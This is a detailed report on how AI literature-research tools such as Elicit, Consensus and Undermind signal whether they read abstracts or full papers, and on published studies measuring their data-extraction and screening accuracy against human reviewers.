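Elicit's "Abstract only" label means different things at different stages. During abstract screening, Elicit hasn't looked for full texts yet, so even an open-access trial can carry the label and lose it later. If the label is still there after Elicit has tried to fetch the papers, retrieval failed and the user should look for the PDF. Two separate labels, such as "not yet requested" and "not found", would distinguish these cases.

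In April 2025, Elicit told users that it didn't have the full text of a paper if there was no option to view the PDF.

Elicit has no label for papers for which it has only a title. Anara, a tool for reading and organising documents, marks a paper "Content unavailable" if it could get neither the full text nor the abstract, and "Abstract only" if it got just the abstract. Anara also says its AI will tell the user when text is missing instead of guessing, but this is the company's description of intended behaviour, not a test result.

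*How deep is your deep research*, an article on Elsevier's website, says that citations in the company's LeapSpace also distinguish full texts from Scopus records, which supply abstracts.

### Citations inside the answer

Consensus has improved most at this level. In October 2025 it announced that its new search agent would use full papers for "deeper, more transparent analysis", according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki. On 6 November, Tay described two marks on the citations in a Deep Search report. A document icon with a tick meant that Consensus had used the full text, not just the title and abstract. The citation's colour showed the paper's category on the Consensus Meter, from green for "yes" to red for "no".

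If Consensus had only the abstract of the migraine trial, the citation would probably be green with no tick. Most readers would presumably notice the colour first and conclude that the drug works. They could infer only from the missing tick that Consensus did not have the result for chronic migraine.

The icon also didn't help anyone find the evidence. When Tay clicked the details button, Consensus didn't seem to jump to the passage it had used. Tay found claims drawn from the body of a paper particularly hard to check.

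By 8 September 2026, hovering over a citation in Consensus showed the text it had used to support the sentence, and clicking "Open" displayed the full paper with the passage highlighted. Readers could now check a claim in a few seconds instead of searching through the whole article. Tay describes the feature but does not measure how often the highlighted passage supports the claim. It is also unclear what "Open" displays if Consensus has only the abstract, or if the reader has no subscription.

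The icon and the passage are most useful together. Suppose the sentence is "the drug was well tolerated" and the highlighted passage is in the abstract. If the citation has a tick, Consensus had the full paper and still relied on the investigators' verdict, so a follow-up question about liver enzymes might bring up the harms table. If there is no tick, the user needs to get the PDF. Tay's September guide mentions the colours and the passages but not the icon, so Consensus may have since changed or removed it.

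When the user hovers over a citation, Scite's assistant also shows a card headed "Why was this reference selected?". A separate list called "Fact checks" marks each retrieved paper as "verified" or "rejected". These marks record whether Scite judged the paper relevant, not whether a claim about it is true, so the list's name is misleading. The list doesn't link to the papers. The study of a rare joint condition that Scite cited as a synthesis of open-access trends was presumably marked "verified".

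Scite is much more precise about citation statements. Mi explains that the user can see each statement and the section of the citing paper it came from. A statement from the results section of a later trial probably deserves more attention than one from an introduction, where researchers often cite papers only for background.

Google's Scholar Labs omits some of the evidence that users normally see. Tay wrote *Scholar Labs Early Review* about a day after the launch in November 2025, and noticed that an AI-written explanation had replaced the usual snippet under each result. The explanation is easier to understand, but the snippet came from the document itself. Tay couldn't tell whether Scholar Labs could use the paywalled text that Google Scholar indexes.

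Users couldn't find out by questioning Labs whether it had read the abstract or the full paper, because it refused to answer questions such as what Figure 1 of a given paper shows. Tay guesses that Google blocks these questions to protect its relationship with publishers. Quick Read, which Google added later, partly avoids this problem because its links appear only on papers the user can open and check.

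Undermind takes another approach and states in the answer itself how much it read. In an example on its connectors page, a researcher with pilot data from 24 people who received tDCS, a weak electric current through the scalp, asks whether the literature supports building a larger study on the results. In the sample answer, Undermind reports that it reviewed 620 papers and read three in full, and it names the three. The search steps list 38 papers as relevant, so a reader can see that about 35 of those weren't read in full.

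The example also shows why this matters. A chatbot without Undermind relies partly on a PubMed abstract that gives a pooled effect of 0.25. The full paper shows that this figure combines accuracy with reaction time, and a table puts the effect on accuracy alone at about 0.09. Undermind wrote the example to sell its product, and real answers may well be less tidy, but any tool that tracks which PDFs it has read could include a sentence like that.

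Through the same connector, a chatbot can check whether each paper has a PDF available and show a card prompting the user to upload any missing PDFs. The card appears only in chatbots that support it, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other chatbots show the same papers as text with links.

Inside Undermind's own workspace, the citation is less informative because it is the same whether the agents used a paper's abstract or its full text. Tay (2026), in *Undermind.ai platform has been revamped with the Undermind Projects Feature*, explains that each paper gets a short key, such as Wan22, and that the agents can use the full text where it is available.

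### Reports and exports

Labels are less useful if they disappear when a user shares the results. Elicit lets users export reports as PDF or Word files, tables as CSV or Excel files, and references in formats for citation managers. Its export instructions don't mention the content labels, so users should check whether a file includes them before sharing it.

In a finished report, Elicit tells users to click on the text to see supporting quotes and reasoning. A colleague with a printed copy can't see these, though exported tables can include the quotes.

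The report includes a PRISMA flow diagram, the standard chart of how a systematic review narrowed down its papers. Elicit automatically fills in how many papers the review excluded for each reason. But if the reviewers kept the migraine trial based on its abstract, the trial isn't among the exclusions, so those counts won't show that nobody checked the full text.

The safest approach is to add an access-level column to the exported table by hand. This is more urgent for work done in the tools that Elicit merged into its Research Agent, because sessions from before 30 September 2026 are now view-only and Elicit plans to delete them in 2027.

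### How much to show

There is a reasonable case for keeping the interface simple. Tay found Consensus more accessible than Undermind for undergraduates and other less advanced users, partly because its coloured citations and charts require no extra effort. Tay also warned that Undermind Projects gave up some of the older version's simplicity, where users could type a question, answer a couple more and walk away. A report on 50 papers with several marks on every sentence would be tiring to read, and many people would soon ignore the marks.

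If a search mode uses only abstracts, readers learn as much from one notice at the top of the answer as they would from a mark on each citation.

Most longer reports mix abstracts and full papers, though, so a general notice that "some papers were available only as abstracts" doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the sentence about liver enzymes. That sentence needs its own label. Wonders (2025), another AI research tool, underlines its summaries of key arguments and shows on hover whether the text is a direct quote from a paper or a paraphrase of several. But it could correctly mark "well tolerated" as a direct quote without telling the reader that the phrase came from the abstract. A label naming the part of the paper, such as "Abstract" or "Results, table of harms", would be more useful.

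Consensus shows the details on hover, which keeps the page clean and seems a good compromise, but readers have to be suspicious enough to check. Iris.ai, another literature tool, doesn't rely on readers checking. According to its help page, *Full-text summarization*, the button for a full-text summary stops working if the user has selected even one paper without full text. This prevents users from mistaking a partly abstract-based summary for a full-text one, but a single paywalled trial can block a summary of 20 papers until the user deselects it.

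For harms and subgroup results, which abstracts often leave out, the tool could write, for example, "the abstract describes the drug as well tolerated; the full paper was not available". This wording is longer, but users see the warning even if they never hover for details, and it stays with the claim when someone copies the sentence into another document.

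## Extraction studies: commercial tools compared with human reviewers

A label or highlighted quote can show which text a research assistant had, but not how well it used that text. Researchers have mostly tested this on data extraction, because finished systematic reviews already contain tables that people filled in by hand. They give the tool some of a review's papers, ask it to fill in the same columns, and compare its entries with the reviewers'.

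In nearly all of these studies, the researchers uploaded the PDFs first. The scores therefore reflect the best case, in which Elicit and similar tools have the full paper, and can't be used to judge the accuracy of a table when the tool had only abstracts.

### Elicit with the PDF in hand

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested Elicit and ChatGPT on 30 articles, ten from each of three systematic reviews. On 5 July 2024 they uploaded every article to both tools, using Elicit's high-accuracy mode and GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They asked for the study population, the study design and the review's primary outcome. Two people had already extracted the same data independently for each review, and their agreed answers served as the reference.

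Elicit scored 92% for both precision and recall, while ChatGPT scored 91% for precision and 89% for recall, a difference that could be due to chance. Elicit got every population and design answer right, and ChatGPT got 90% of the population answers and 97% of the design answers right. Both tools did worse on outcomes, where Elicit got 23 of 30 right and ChatGPT got 24.

The scoring was a little generous, since an answer with one missing item still counted as right. "Recall" here is the number of right answers divided by all 90 questions, which is an unusual definition. Under the usual formula, Elicit would have scored 100% because it never returned an empty answer.

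Seven of the 180 answers, four from Elicit and three from ChatGPT, contained what the researchers call confabulations. Five of the seven included a number that wasn't in the PDF. A made-up dropout rate for the migraine trial therefore wouldn't prove that the tool had read only the abstract.

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, found about the same rate of wrong answers but far more gaps. In August and September 2024 they uploaded 20 randomised trials to Elicit and extracted seven variables from each. They compared the answers with those on FIT-Nursing Care, a German-language website where one trained reviewer summarises each trial and another checks the summary. The table gives the number of trials in each category.

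| Variable | Elicit gave more | Equal | Partly equal, with important data missing | Deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study objectives | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Sample characteristics | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Participant count | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Outcome measured | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Intervention effects | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

Only 4.3% of the extractions deviated from the human version, but 45.7% matched it only partly. Study design, which is easy to extract, accounted for nearly half of the cases in which Elicit gave more information than the human reviewers.

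The last row, on the intervention's effects, matters most to anyone who wants to know whether a treatment works. Elicit never contradicted the reviewers there, but in 19 of 20 trials (95%) it left out something important. For the migraine trial, such an answer might give the 1.8 days and omit the result for chronic migraine. A tool that read only the abstract would give the same answer, so readers can't tell from an incomplete answer whether the tool had the full paper.

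Some of those gaps probably arose because Elicit couldn't read figures at the time, and five of the trials presented data in charts, graphs or tables. Elicit improved its table extraction in early 2025, so it might well do better if the test were repeated.

Blank cells are also an unreliable sign that a tool lacked the full text. Meliante, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, uploaded all the papers from four glaucoma reviews and asked Elicit to rebuild the reviews' tables. Of 1,274 cells, Elicit filled in 51.4% accurately and 12.5% incorrectly, and left 22.4% blank. ChatPDF, a tool for questioning uploaded PDFs, got 60.3% right and left 17.6% blank. Both did worse when the information was in tables or graphs. The researchers date their work to February 2023, so the percentages are nearly useless as a guide to the current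 products, but all 285 cells that Elicit left blank were for papers it had been given.

General chatbot models have also tended to leave things out. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, gave PDFs of 58 trials to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini. Most of what the models extracted was right, but they missed a lot. Prompts that named the outcomes to look for raised recall by up to 15%, which suggests that the models were able to extract some of the data they had missed.

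### Elicit as a second reviewer

*Evaluating the AI Tool “Elicit” as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by Elicit and by human reviewers with a reference reached by consensus. The comparison covered 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the human reviewers 86.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

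The abstract of the December 2025 study does not give the version of Elicit or describe how it received the papers. The researchers probably uploaded PDFs, since the human reviewers needed the full papers too. If they let Elicit find the text itself, some of its errors could have come from reading only abstracts, and the 81.4% figure would combine results from abstracts and full papers.

Whenever Elicit and the human reviewer gave the same answer, it was correct. Hilkenmeier and colleagues therefore propose that one person and Elicit each extract the data, and that people recheck only the disagreements. Given the two accuracy rates, both must have been right on between 68% and 81% of the 602 data points, which leaves roughly 19% to 32% (112 to 192 data points) to recheck.

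The perfect record needs some caution, though. If the researchers reached consensus by discussing only the disagreements, they would have had no reason to question an answer that both sides gave, and a shared mistake would have counted as correct. Helms Andersen and colleagues offer some independent reassurance, having found that Elicit and ChatGPT both fell short on only four of 90 questions and made the same error on just one.

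*Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* (2025) followed six reviews in progress. Claude extracted the data, a person verified it, and assessors who didn't know which method had produced an answer judged the results. The reviews yielded 9,341 data elements, far more than any test of Elicit described here. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, give the accuracy as 91.0%. That figure measures Claude and the reviewer together, so it isn't directly comparable with Elicit's 81.4%, which measures software alone.

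The dermatology result is already being used to justify Elicit in other fields. *Digital Health Interventions to Prevent Posttraumatic Arthritis After Traumatic Knee Injury*, a review from October 2026, cites 81.4% against 86.7% as grounds for using the tool. Its reviewers used Elicit sensibly, since they uploaded every report and one of them checked the output. The same figures would give much weaker support to a table that Elicit filled from its own search, with half the papers present only as abstracts.

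### The same PDFs on another day

Most of these studies ran each tool once. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, ran Elicit three times on the same PDFs. The papers came from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. For each review, they refined their prompts on eight papers, then tested them on eight others. Elicit gave them free accounts but took no part in designing the study.

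Of 90 variables, 20 never reached the target of 87% accuracy in five attempts at refining the prompt. The other 70 went on to the test with new papers, and 22 of those fell below the target. A prompt that works on a handful of articles may suit only those articles.

The comparison of the three runs covers 536 values. Elicit was right on 86.6% in the first run and 85.6% when a colleague repeated it from another account. Elicit then switched everyone to its high-accuracy mode, and in June 2025 it was right on 82.1%. The drop was not quite statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the new mode helped.

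The supporting quotes changed much more than the values. Between the first two runs, Elicit gave the same value about 90% of the time but the same quote for only 200 of the 536 values. After the switch to high accuracy, 51 quotes matched the originals. A quote is therefore not a dependable record of where a value came from. If the quote beside "adverse events" comes from the abstract, that is still a reason to open the migraine paper, but the next run might quote the results section for the same value.

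For 26 variables, two people had also extracted the data independently. They disagreed with each other on 1.9% of the values, while Elicit's answers differed from the agreed ones on 10.6%. Many of these variables were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper included a conflict-of-interest statement. That may explain why people did so much better here than in the dermatology study, where they were right 86.7% of the time.

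### Why the scores can't be ranked

The differences between these results are not enough to conclude that Elicit is better at diabetes research than at dermatology, or that it got worse after July 2024.

| Study | Papers | Elicit version or date | Human reference | PDFs uploaded | Elicit's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meliante and colleagues | All papers in 4 reviews | February 2023 | Published review tables | Yes | 51.4% accurate |
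| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 30 | July 2024, high-accuracy mode | Two independent extractions | Yes | 92% precision and recall |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 20 | August to September 2024 | One reviewer's summary, checked by another | Yes | 4.3% deviating, 45.7% partly equal |
| Lagisz and colleagues | 56 | Standard mode, then high-accuracy mode in June 2025 | Double-extracted or cross-checked data | Yes | 86.6%, then 82.1% |
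| Hilkenmeier and colleagues | 43 | Not given in the abstract | Consensus | Not given in the abstract | 81.4% accurate |

The way incomplete answers are scored can by itself change a tool's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, only half of Elicit's extractions were at least as complete as the reviewers'. Elicit's accuracy is therefore 50% if partly equal answers count as wrong, but 95.7% if any answer without a false statement counts as right.

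Helms Andersen and colleagues' data give 89% under the strict rule and 95.6% under the lenient one. The two studies' results are 39 points apart under the strict rule but almost identical under the lenient one. Elicit's answers seem to have been false at about the same rate in both studies, but the studies differ in how detailed the human reference was and how carefully the researchers wrote their prompts. Helms Andersen and colleagues refined their prompts in four rounds, while Bianchi and colleagues mostly used Elicit's standard columns and adjusted two.

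The choice of variables affects the measured accuracy nearly as much. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that GPT-4o filled in 81.6% of background facts without error but only 64.4% of outcomes, from the same 36 studies. The combined figure would be about 77% across all the extracted items, or 73% if a researcher had asked for equal numbers of background facts and outcomes.

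Sanchez-Piedra and colleagues found a similar split with GPT-4, which matched the human reviewers on all ten study-design items but on only 18 of 30 items about interventions, outcomes and findings. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test of an AI review tool in health economics, reports a different pattern. The tool's accuracy averaged 73%, and was highest for patients' use of healthcare (84%) and lowest for study characteristics (63%). The PDFs were available in that test too.

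The age of these studies is also a problem. The tests of Elicit that report dates ran between February 2023 and June 2025, and the models inside these products have improved greatly since then. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol from June, describes a comparison that will use Claude Sonnet 4.6. Today's tools probably make fewer mistakes with a paper they have, but even a better model can't extract a harms table that is missing from the text it receives.

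### Elicit's own figures

Elicit claims better results than most of the independent studies found. Its announcement of an upgraded systematic review workflow, apparently from spring 2026, reports 96% accuracy in extracting methods, participants and interventions. The announcement doesn't give the number of papers, the scoring rule or the text available to the software.

That list leaves out outcomes. Helms Andersen and colleagues found that Elicit was perfect on populations and study designs but right on only 77% of outcomes, so 96% may describe the easier part of the job. However, interventions accounted for three of Elicit's six deviating answers in Bianchi and colleagues' study, so a score of 96% on interventions would be real progress.

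Elicit also cites a randomised noninferiority trial, which it describes as a preprint. Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than an existing one by more than a margin set in advance. Elicit reports that its hallucination rate of 1.0% matched that of experienced human reviewers across 5,100 data points. The trial's design is the most impressive behind any of the company's claims, but Elicit doesn't name the trial's authors or funder in the announcement, or say whether the researchers uploaded PDFs.

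Even if a 1.0% hallucination rate is accurate, many cells could still be incomplete. The rate would amount to about 51 hallucinated values if Elicit had extracted all 5,100 data points, but that count would not include omissions, such as reporting the migraine drug's main effect and leaving out the liver enzymes. Definitions of hallucination also differ. Helms Andersen and colleagues classed about 4% of Elicit's answers as confabulations, including mislabelled numbers, and a narrower definition would give a lower rate.

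*How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review* explains Elicit's earlier figures in more detail. The company checked its extractions against 128 carefully vetted answers to standard questions, such as the number of participants. A language model compared each extraction with the vetted answer and the text of the paper, and judged 94% accurate. In previous tests, verdicts like these had agreed with human ones 89% of the time. The 94% is only a rough estimate, because this 11% disagreement rate is larger than the 6% error rate the model measured.

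Elicit's highest accuracy figure, 99.4%, comes from VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used the tool to expand a review of educational interventions from 50 papers to 550. The firm's experts checked 1,511 extractions and found nine mistakes. Elicit presents this as a customer story and doesn't describe the variables extracted. The score is believable for questions that papers answer plainly.

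Scott Spillias and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared Elicit with GPT-4 Turbo on papers about managing fisheries. Elicit highlights that its tool almost never missed information that was in a paper. As Lagisz and colleagues explain, the CSIRO team left out papers that didn't contain an answer to the question. That is reasonable for testing how well a tool finds information, but it removes every case in which the tool should have left the answer blank.

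### Screening abstracts and screening full papers

Elicit's separate published scores for its two screening stages seem at first to provide the missing comparison between abstracts and full papers. Sensitivity is the share of relevant papers that the software keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that it removes.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit, abstracts | 97% | 93% |
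| Elicit, full text | 99.5% | 70% |
| Two human reviewers, abstracts | 98% | 69% |

In the table, Elicit is much worse at spotting irrelevant papers when it has the whole paper, more likely because the papers are different than because the extra text hurts. Suppose a search on migraine drugs returns 2,000 papers, of which 100 are relevant. At Elicit's rates, abstract screening keeps 97 of the relevant papers and 133 of the other 1,900. Those 133 had abstracts that looked right, perhaps because they describe the right drug in the wrong age group.

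Abstract screening has already removed the papers that were easy to reject, so full-text screening has to separate 97 relevant papers from 133 near misses. At 70% specificity, it removes 93 of the near misses and lets 40 through. That specificity looks poor on its own, but the two stages together would have removed 98% of the irrelevant papers. This calculation assumes that Elicit measured full-text screening on papers that had passed the abstract stage. Elicit doesn't say so in the announcement, but its workflow runs in that order.

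The gain in sensitivity from 97% to 99.5% is no better evidence that reading full text helps. Papers that reach the second stage already look relevant, which makes them easier to keep. A more lenient cutoff would also raise sensitivity and lower specificity, whatever text the model read. Users can also set different criteria for the two stages, so "relevant" may not mean the same thing in both.

Elicit's earlier screening test shows how much the choice of papers can affect the results. The company took its relevant papers from those included in 58 published reviews. For the irrelevant papers, it ran each review's question through Consensus and kept the results, except those that a language model considered too relevant. The tool kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and removed 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. The exclusion avoided counting relevant papers as irrelevant, but it probably also removed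 many of the near misses that make real screening hard. The rise in specificity from 62.8% in this test to 93% in the later one could come from better models, a different set of papers or both.

Other companies' scores should be read with the same caution. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* compares a review platform called ISLaR with human reviewers, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The platform's agreement with the reviewers rose from 0.50 on abstracts to 0.73 on full papers. But agreement between the human reviewers also rose, from 0.65 to 0.75, and the full-paper stage again included only papers that had passed the abstract stage. To isolate the effect of the text, a researcher would have to screen the same papers against the same criteria twice, once from abstracts and once from full papers, as some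 of the controlled experiments do with other systems.

### A supplied PDF is not always a PDF read

Uploading a paper doesn't guarantee that the model receives its contents. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024) compares the ordinary web versions of Claude 2 and GPT-4 on ten articles from a finished review. Claude accepted PDFs directly, but GPT-4 needed a third-party plug-in to open and convert them to text.

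Claude extracted 96.3% of the data correctly and GPT-4 only 68.8%, but the researchers traced most of GPT-4's errors to the plug-in. When they gave both models selected text from the same PDFs, Claude's accuracy rose to 98.7% and GPT-4's to 100%. Part of that gain may come from having less text to search, but GPT-4's 31-point increase is consistent with the plug-in having converted the PDFs badly.

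Both products have long since replaced those versions, and chatbots now open PDFs without such plug-ins. But the weak point remains wherever software has to turn a page into text before a model can use it.

Studies of Elicit mostly avoid this failure by design. Helms Andersen and colleagues chose only articles with searchable text and excluded scanned ones. Lagisz and colleagues dropped PDFs that Elicit couldn't process, which were mostly older papers. Both exclusions make sense in a test of extraction, but users can't leave out papers they need. Someone reviewing migraine drugs from the 1980s may have to rely on scans, and the published scores are too high for those papers.

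In four cases, the human reviewers had used special software to measure values off a chart. Helms Andersen and colleagues gave the AI tools full marks in these cases if they found everything else. Elicit's more expensive plans can now read charts, so the same test today wouldn't need that allowance.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

When an uploaded paper doesn't mention dropouts, the software is in much the same position as when it reads an abstract that omits them. Extraction studies that include items missing from the papers therefore offer some indirect evidence about abstract-only reading.

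Most of the headline scores don't show whether a tool leaves a cell empty when the paper has no answer. Helms Andersen and colleagues, for example, asked each tool 90 questions that all had an answer in the paper, so their test could not penalize a tool that always wrote something, with or without grounds, for failing to leave a cell empty.

Other tests had mixed results. In the 2024 comparison, Claude 2 and GPT-4 both recognised when an item was missing from the PDF. ISLaR was much worse at this. In a test on 21 studies, its recall was 0.98 but its specificity was only 0.42, which suggests that it left blank fewer than half of the fields that should have been blank. Many of its false answers were years it took from elsewhere in the text when asked which year's prices a study had used.

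*AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on 112 studies of virtual characters used in teaching. The percentages here are calculated from its figures and cover only the items that a human coder had marked as not reported. For facts that papers normally state outright, such as how long a study lasted, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed that the item was missing about 71% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 88%. For categories that the coder had to assign, such as a character's role, agreement was only about 19% for Pro and 32% for Flash. These models date from 2024, but the gap between the two kinds of question is large enough to take seriously. Models seem much more likely to guess when a question requires interpretation.

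Lagisz and colleagues also saw Elicit report conflict-of-interest statements in papers that had none, and treat a mention of ethics approval as proof that the researchers had registered their study plan. It missed funding statements in most of the papers.

If the Gemini results carry over to abstracts, a user who has to work with the migraine trial's abstract would do better to ask "How many people had raised liver enzymes?", which calls for a stated fact, than "Was the drug safe?", which calls for interpretation. The tool could still invent a number, but it would be more likely to leave the cell blank. Nobody has checked whether the results carry over, and one important difference from full papers is that abstracts often hint at an answer, as "well tolerated" does.

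### No test on abstracts alone

No published study seems to have measured how accurately Elicit, Consensus or SciSpace extracts data from papers it holds only as abstracts. This is surprising because research on automated extraction used to rely mostly on abstracts. Li and colleagues cite a review in which 84% of earlier extraction methods worked on abstracts and only 25% attempted full trial reports. Once products could process whole PDFs, researchers understandably tested that new ability and not extraction from abstracts.

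The closest substitutes are informal tests. In September 2025, Jonathan Jarry of the McGill Office for Science and Society tested Consensus, mostly in Quick mode, which he describes as using only abstracts. He asked three times how safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is in pregnancy. Two answers raised concerns about the child's brain development. The third added that the illness or fever being treated might be the real cause. When Jarry put the question to eight AI tools, Consensus mentioned that possibility in both Quick and Pro modes, so Quick could evidently find the point in abstracts but didn't always include it.

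Amy Bergeron, a medical librarian at the Université de Montréal, asked Consensus about two ways of rebuilding the mouth after cancer surgery. In Quick mode, the answer was that pedicled flaps, which keep their original blood supply, cause more complications than free flaps. Pro mode, which can use full text, gave the opposite answer. When Jarry repeated the question, the answers from both modes favoured pedicled flaps, so Quick's answer had reversed without any change in its access to full text. The two modes may also have drawn on different papers, so the original contradiction can't show what the abstracts contributed.

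In March 2024, HKUST Library's *Trust in AI* compared Scite, Elicit, Consensus and Scopus AI on one question, whether sleeping less leads to weight gain. The sources mostly supported the answers, but sometimes a tool treated an introductory remark in an abstract as the study's finding. This error is particularly likely with abstracts because they often open with a sentence of background and contain little other text that could correct it. Scopus AI, which uses only abstracts, did worst, and some of its sources didn't support its claims. Elicit and Consensus also appeared to rely mainly on abstracts but did better, so the model or the choice of papers must have mattered too.

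A proper test would take fairly little work, because the most laborious part, the human extraction, is already done. Researchers could take the 56 test papers from Lagisz and colleagues' study, have Elicit fill in the table from the abstracts, then upload the PDFs and run the same prompts again. They would need to count correct values, justified blanks and invented values separately, because with a single accuracy score, a tool that left the migraine trial's dropout rate blank could score the same as one that produced a false figure.

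## Controlled experiments: the same system given abstracts or full papers

Several research groups have tested their own systems with abstracts in one run and full papers in another, keeping the search software and language model fixed. Any difference in the results should then come mostly from the text, which isn't true of differences between Consensus's Quick and Pro modes. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a commercial product.

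### Finding a paper when its abstract omits the fact

*Dictyostelium* is an amoeba that biologists use to study how cells move and develop. Curators of its online database, dictyBase, write short factual notes on its genes and cite the paper that supports each note. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,656 of these notes into search queries. For each query, the software had to find the cited paper among 20,447 articles about the amoeba.

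One note states that RNA from the gene *pkaC* rises during normal development and peaks at 20 hours. The abstract of the cited paper describes the study only in general terms, so a search of abstracts would find little that matches the claim. To see how common this is, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with the abstract of the paper it cites. Among the 1,642 pairs they could test with full text, the abstract supported the claim in detail in 707, supported only its main point in 585, and didn't give enough support in the other 350.

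The system used keyword and semantic search to choose 1,000 candidates, which a second model then reranked. One version indexed only the abstract of each article. The other also indexed passages from the body and ranked each article by its best passage.

| Support in the abstract | Pairs | Cited paper among the 1,000 candidates: abstracts only | With full text | Ranking score: abstracts only | With full text |
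|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In detail | 707 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Main point only | 585 | 98.6% | 99.8% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Not enough | 350 | 78.4% | 97.2% | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The ranking score is an average over queries. A query scores 1 if the cited paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth place. Anything lower scores 0.

Full text made little difference to whether the software found papers whose abstracts contained the claim, because it nearly always found them without it. For the queries in the bottom row, though, the abstract-only search missed more than a fifth of the cited papers. Adding body passages cut the misses to under 3%. It improved the ranking for 46.6% of these queries and worsened it for 8.0%.

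One of the improved queries was about mutants that lack the gene *gefE* and respond less than normal cells to a chemical signal called DIF. The cited paper's abstract covers the developmental background but not this result. The paper ranked 54th when the search used abstracts and first when it used full text. With abstracts, a tool that reads only the top 20 or even the top 50 papers would have left it out of its answer.

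Even with full text, the ranking score in the bottom row is less than half the score in the top row. Wang and colleagues attribute this to extra competition. Each article now has many passages, and some will resemble the query by chance.

A better query can raise a paper's ranking without full text. One query used the gene name *DetA*, but the cited article used the synonym DET1, and the software ranked the article 39th. When the researchers added DET1 to the query, the article moved to first place.

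### What happens to the papers left as abstracts

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how papers with only an abstract rank when a tool has the full text of others. The researchers also scored all 1,857 pairs, including 215 from queries for which they had no full text of a cited paper. Subtracting the results for the other 1,642 pairs from those for the whole set gives the results for these 215. Their average ranking score fell from about 0.60 to about 0.51 when body passages were added for other articles.

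Wang and colleagues point out that the mixed index still did better overall. But a paywalled paper may become harder to find when a tool adds the full text of competing papers. For example, if Consensus signs another publisher, the migraine trial could drop down the list because its own publisher hasn't signed.

This effect may also have made the main result better than it would be in a real product. The researchers had full text for 1,124 of the 1,289 cited articles. If most of the other 19,000 articles in the collection had only abstracts, most right answers had many passages that could match a query, while most wrong answers had only one.

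The labels also call for some caution, because a language model assigned them and experts didn't check them in detail. A curator's citation identifies only one suitable paper, so some of the articles that outranked it may have been good answers too.

### Why longer text didn't always help search

In 2024, Ajith and colleagues compared abstracts with full text on their 597 questions about machine learning and language processing, and found no consistent gain from full text. GritLM, their best embedding model, did worse with full text on the most specific questions that researchers had written about their own papers. It placed the right paper in the top five for 82.5% of these questions with abstracts and 73.0% with full text.

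The models couldn't process most of the extra text. GritLM accepted at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and the other embedding models accepted 512 tokens. The papers averaged 6,041 words, so "full text" meant the abstract and part of what followed it. A table of results near the end of a paper would not have affected its embedding. Developers had also trained such models mostly on short documents, which averaged under 80 words in two common training sets.

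The keyword search had no such limit, and its results were even more mixed. With full text, it found more of the right papers in its top five for specific questions that researchers wrote (71.6%, up from 62.6%), but far fewer for specific questions that GPT-4 wrote from sentences citing a paper (23.8%, down from 38.5%).

That drop probably has to do with where the questions came from. A long paper describes many other papers, so its body can match a question that one of them answers. Of the 351 questions based on citations, 98 came from papers in the same family of conferences that made up most of the collection. In those cases, the citing paper could appear in the search results, with the sentence behind the question in its body, and outrank the paper it cited.

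Cutting papers into passages, as in the *Dictyostelium* study, avoids the length limit, but a search can still return a paper that merely mentions the right result.

### Reading more of the papers already found

An AI agent can also search abstracts and then open the promising papers. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, with 207 computer science projects. An agent then received each project's early research question and had to find those papers among about 191,000.

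For the reading experiment, the agent ran on GPT-4.1 and always searched abstracts. The researchers varied what it could read after a search, using 50 broad questions and 50 narrower ones. Besides a version limited to abstracts, they tried letting it read:

- the introduction
- the methods
- the bibliography
- the introduction and the bibliography
- the full paper
- any one section it asked for

The choice of reading policy made little difference, changing the share of the right papers in the agent's top 20 by at most 4 percentage points. On the narrower questions, the best policy found 50% of the right papers, while a plain embedding search with no agent found 55%.

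Extra reading can't help with a paper that the agent hasn't found, and in the main experiments about half of the right papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. The task also suits abstracts, which are often enough to show that a method could be useful elsewhere but are much less likely to mention details such as liver enzymes. When GPT-4.1 had to explain from the title and abstract why a paper might help a project, its reason matched the researcher's own in 76% of 219 cases, although GPT-4.1 also judged the matches.

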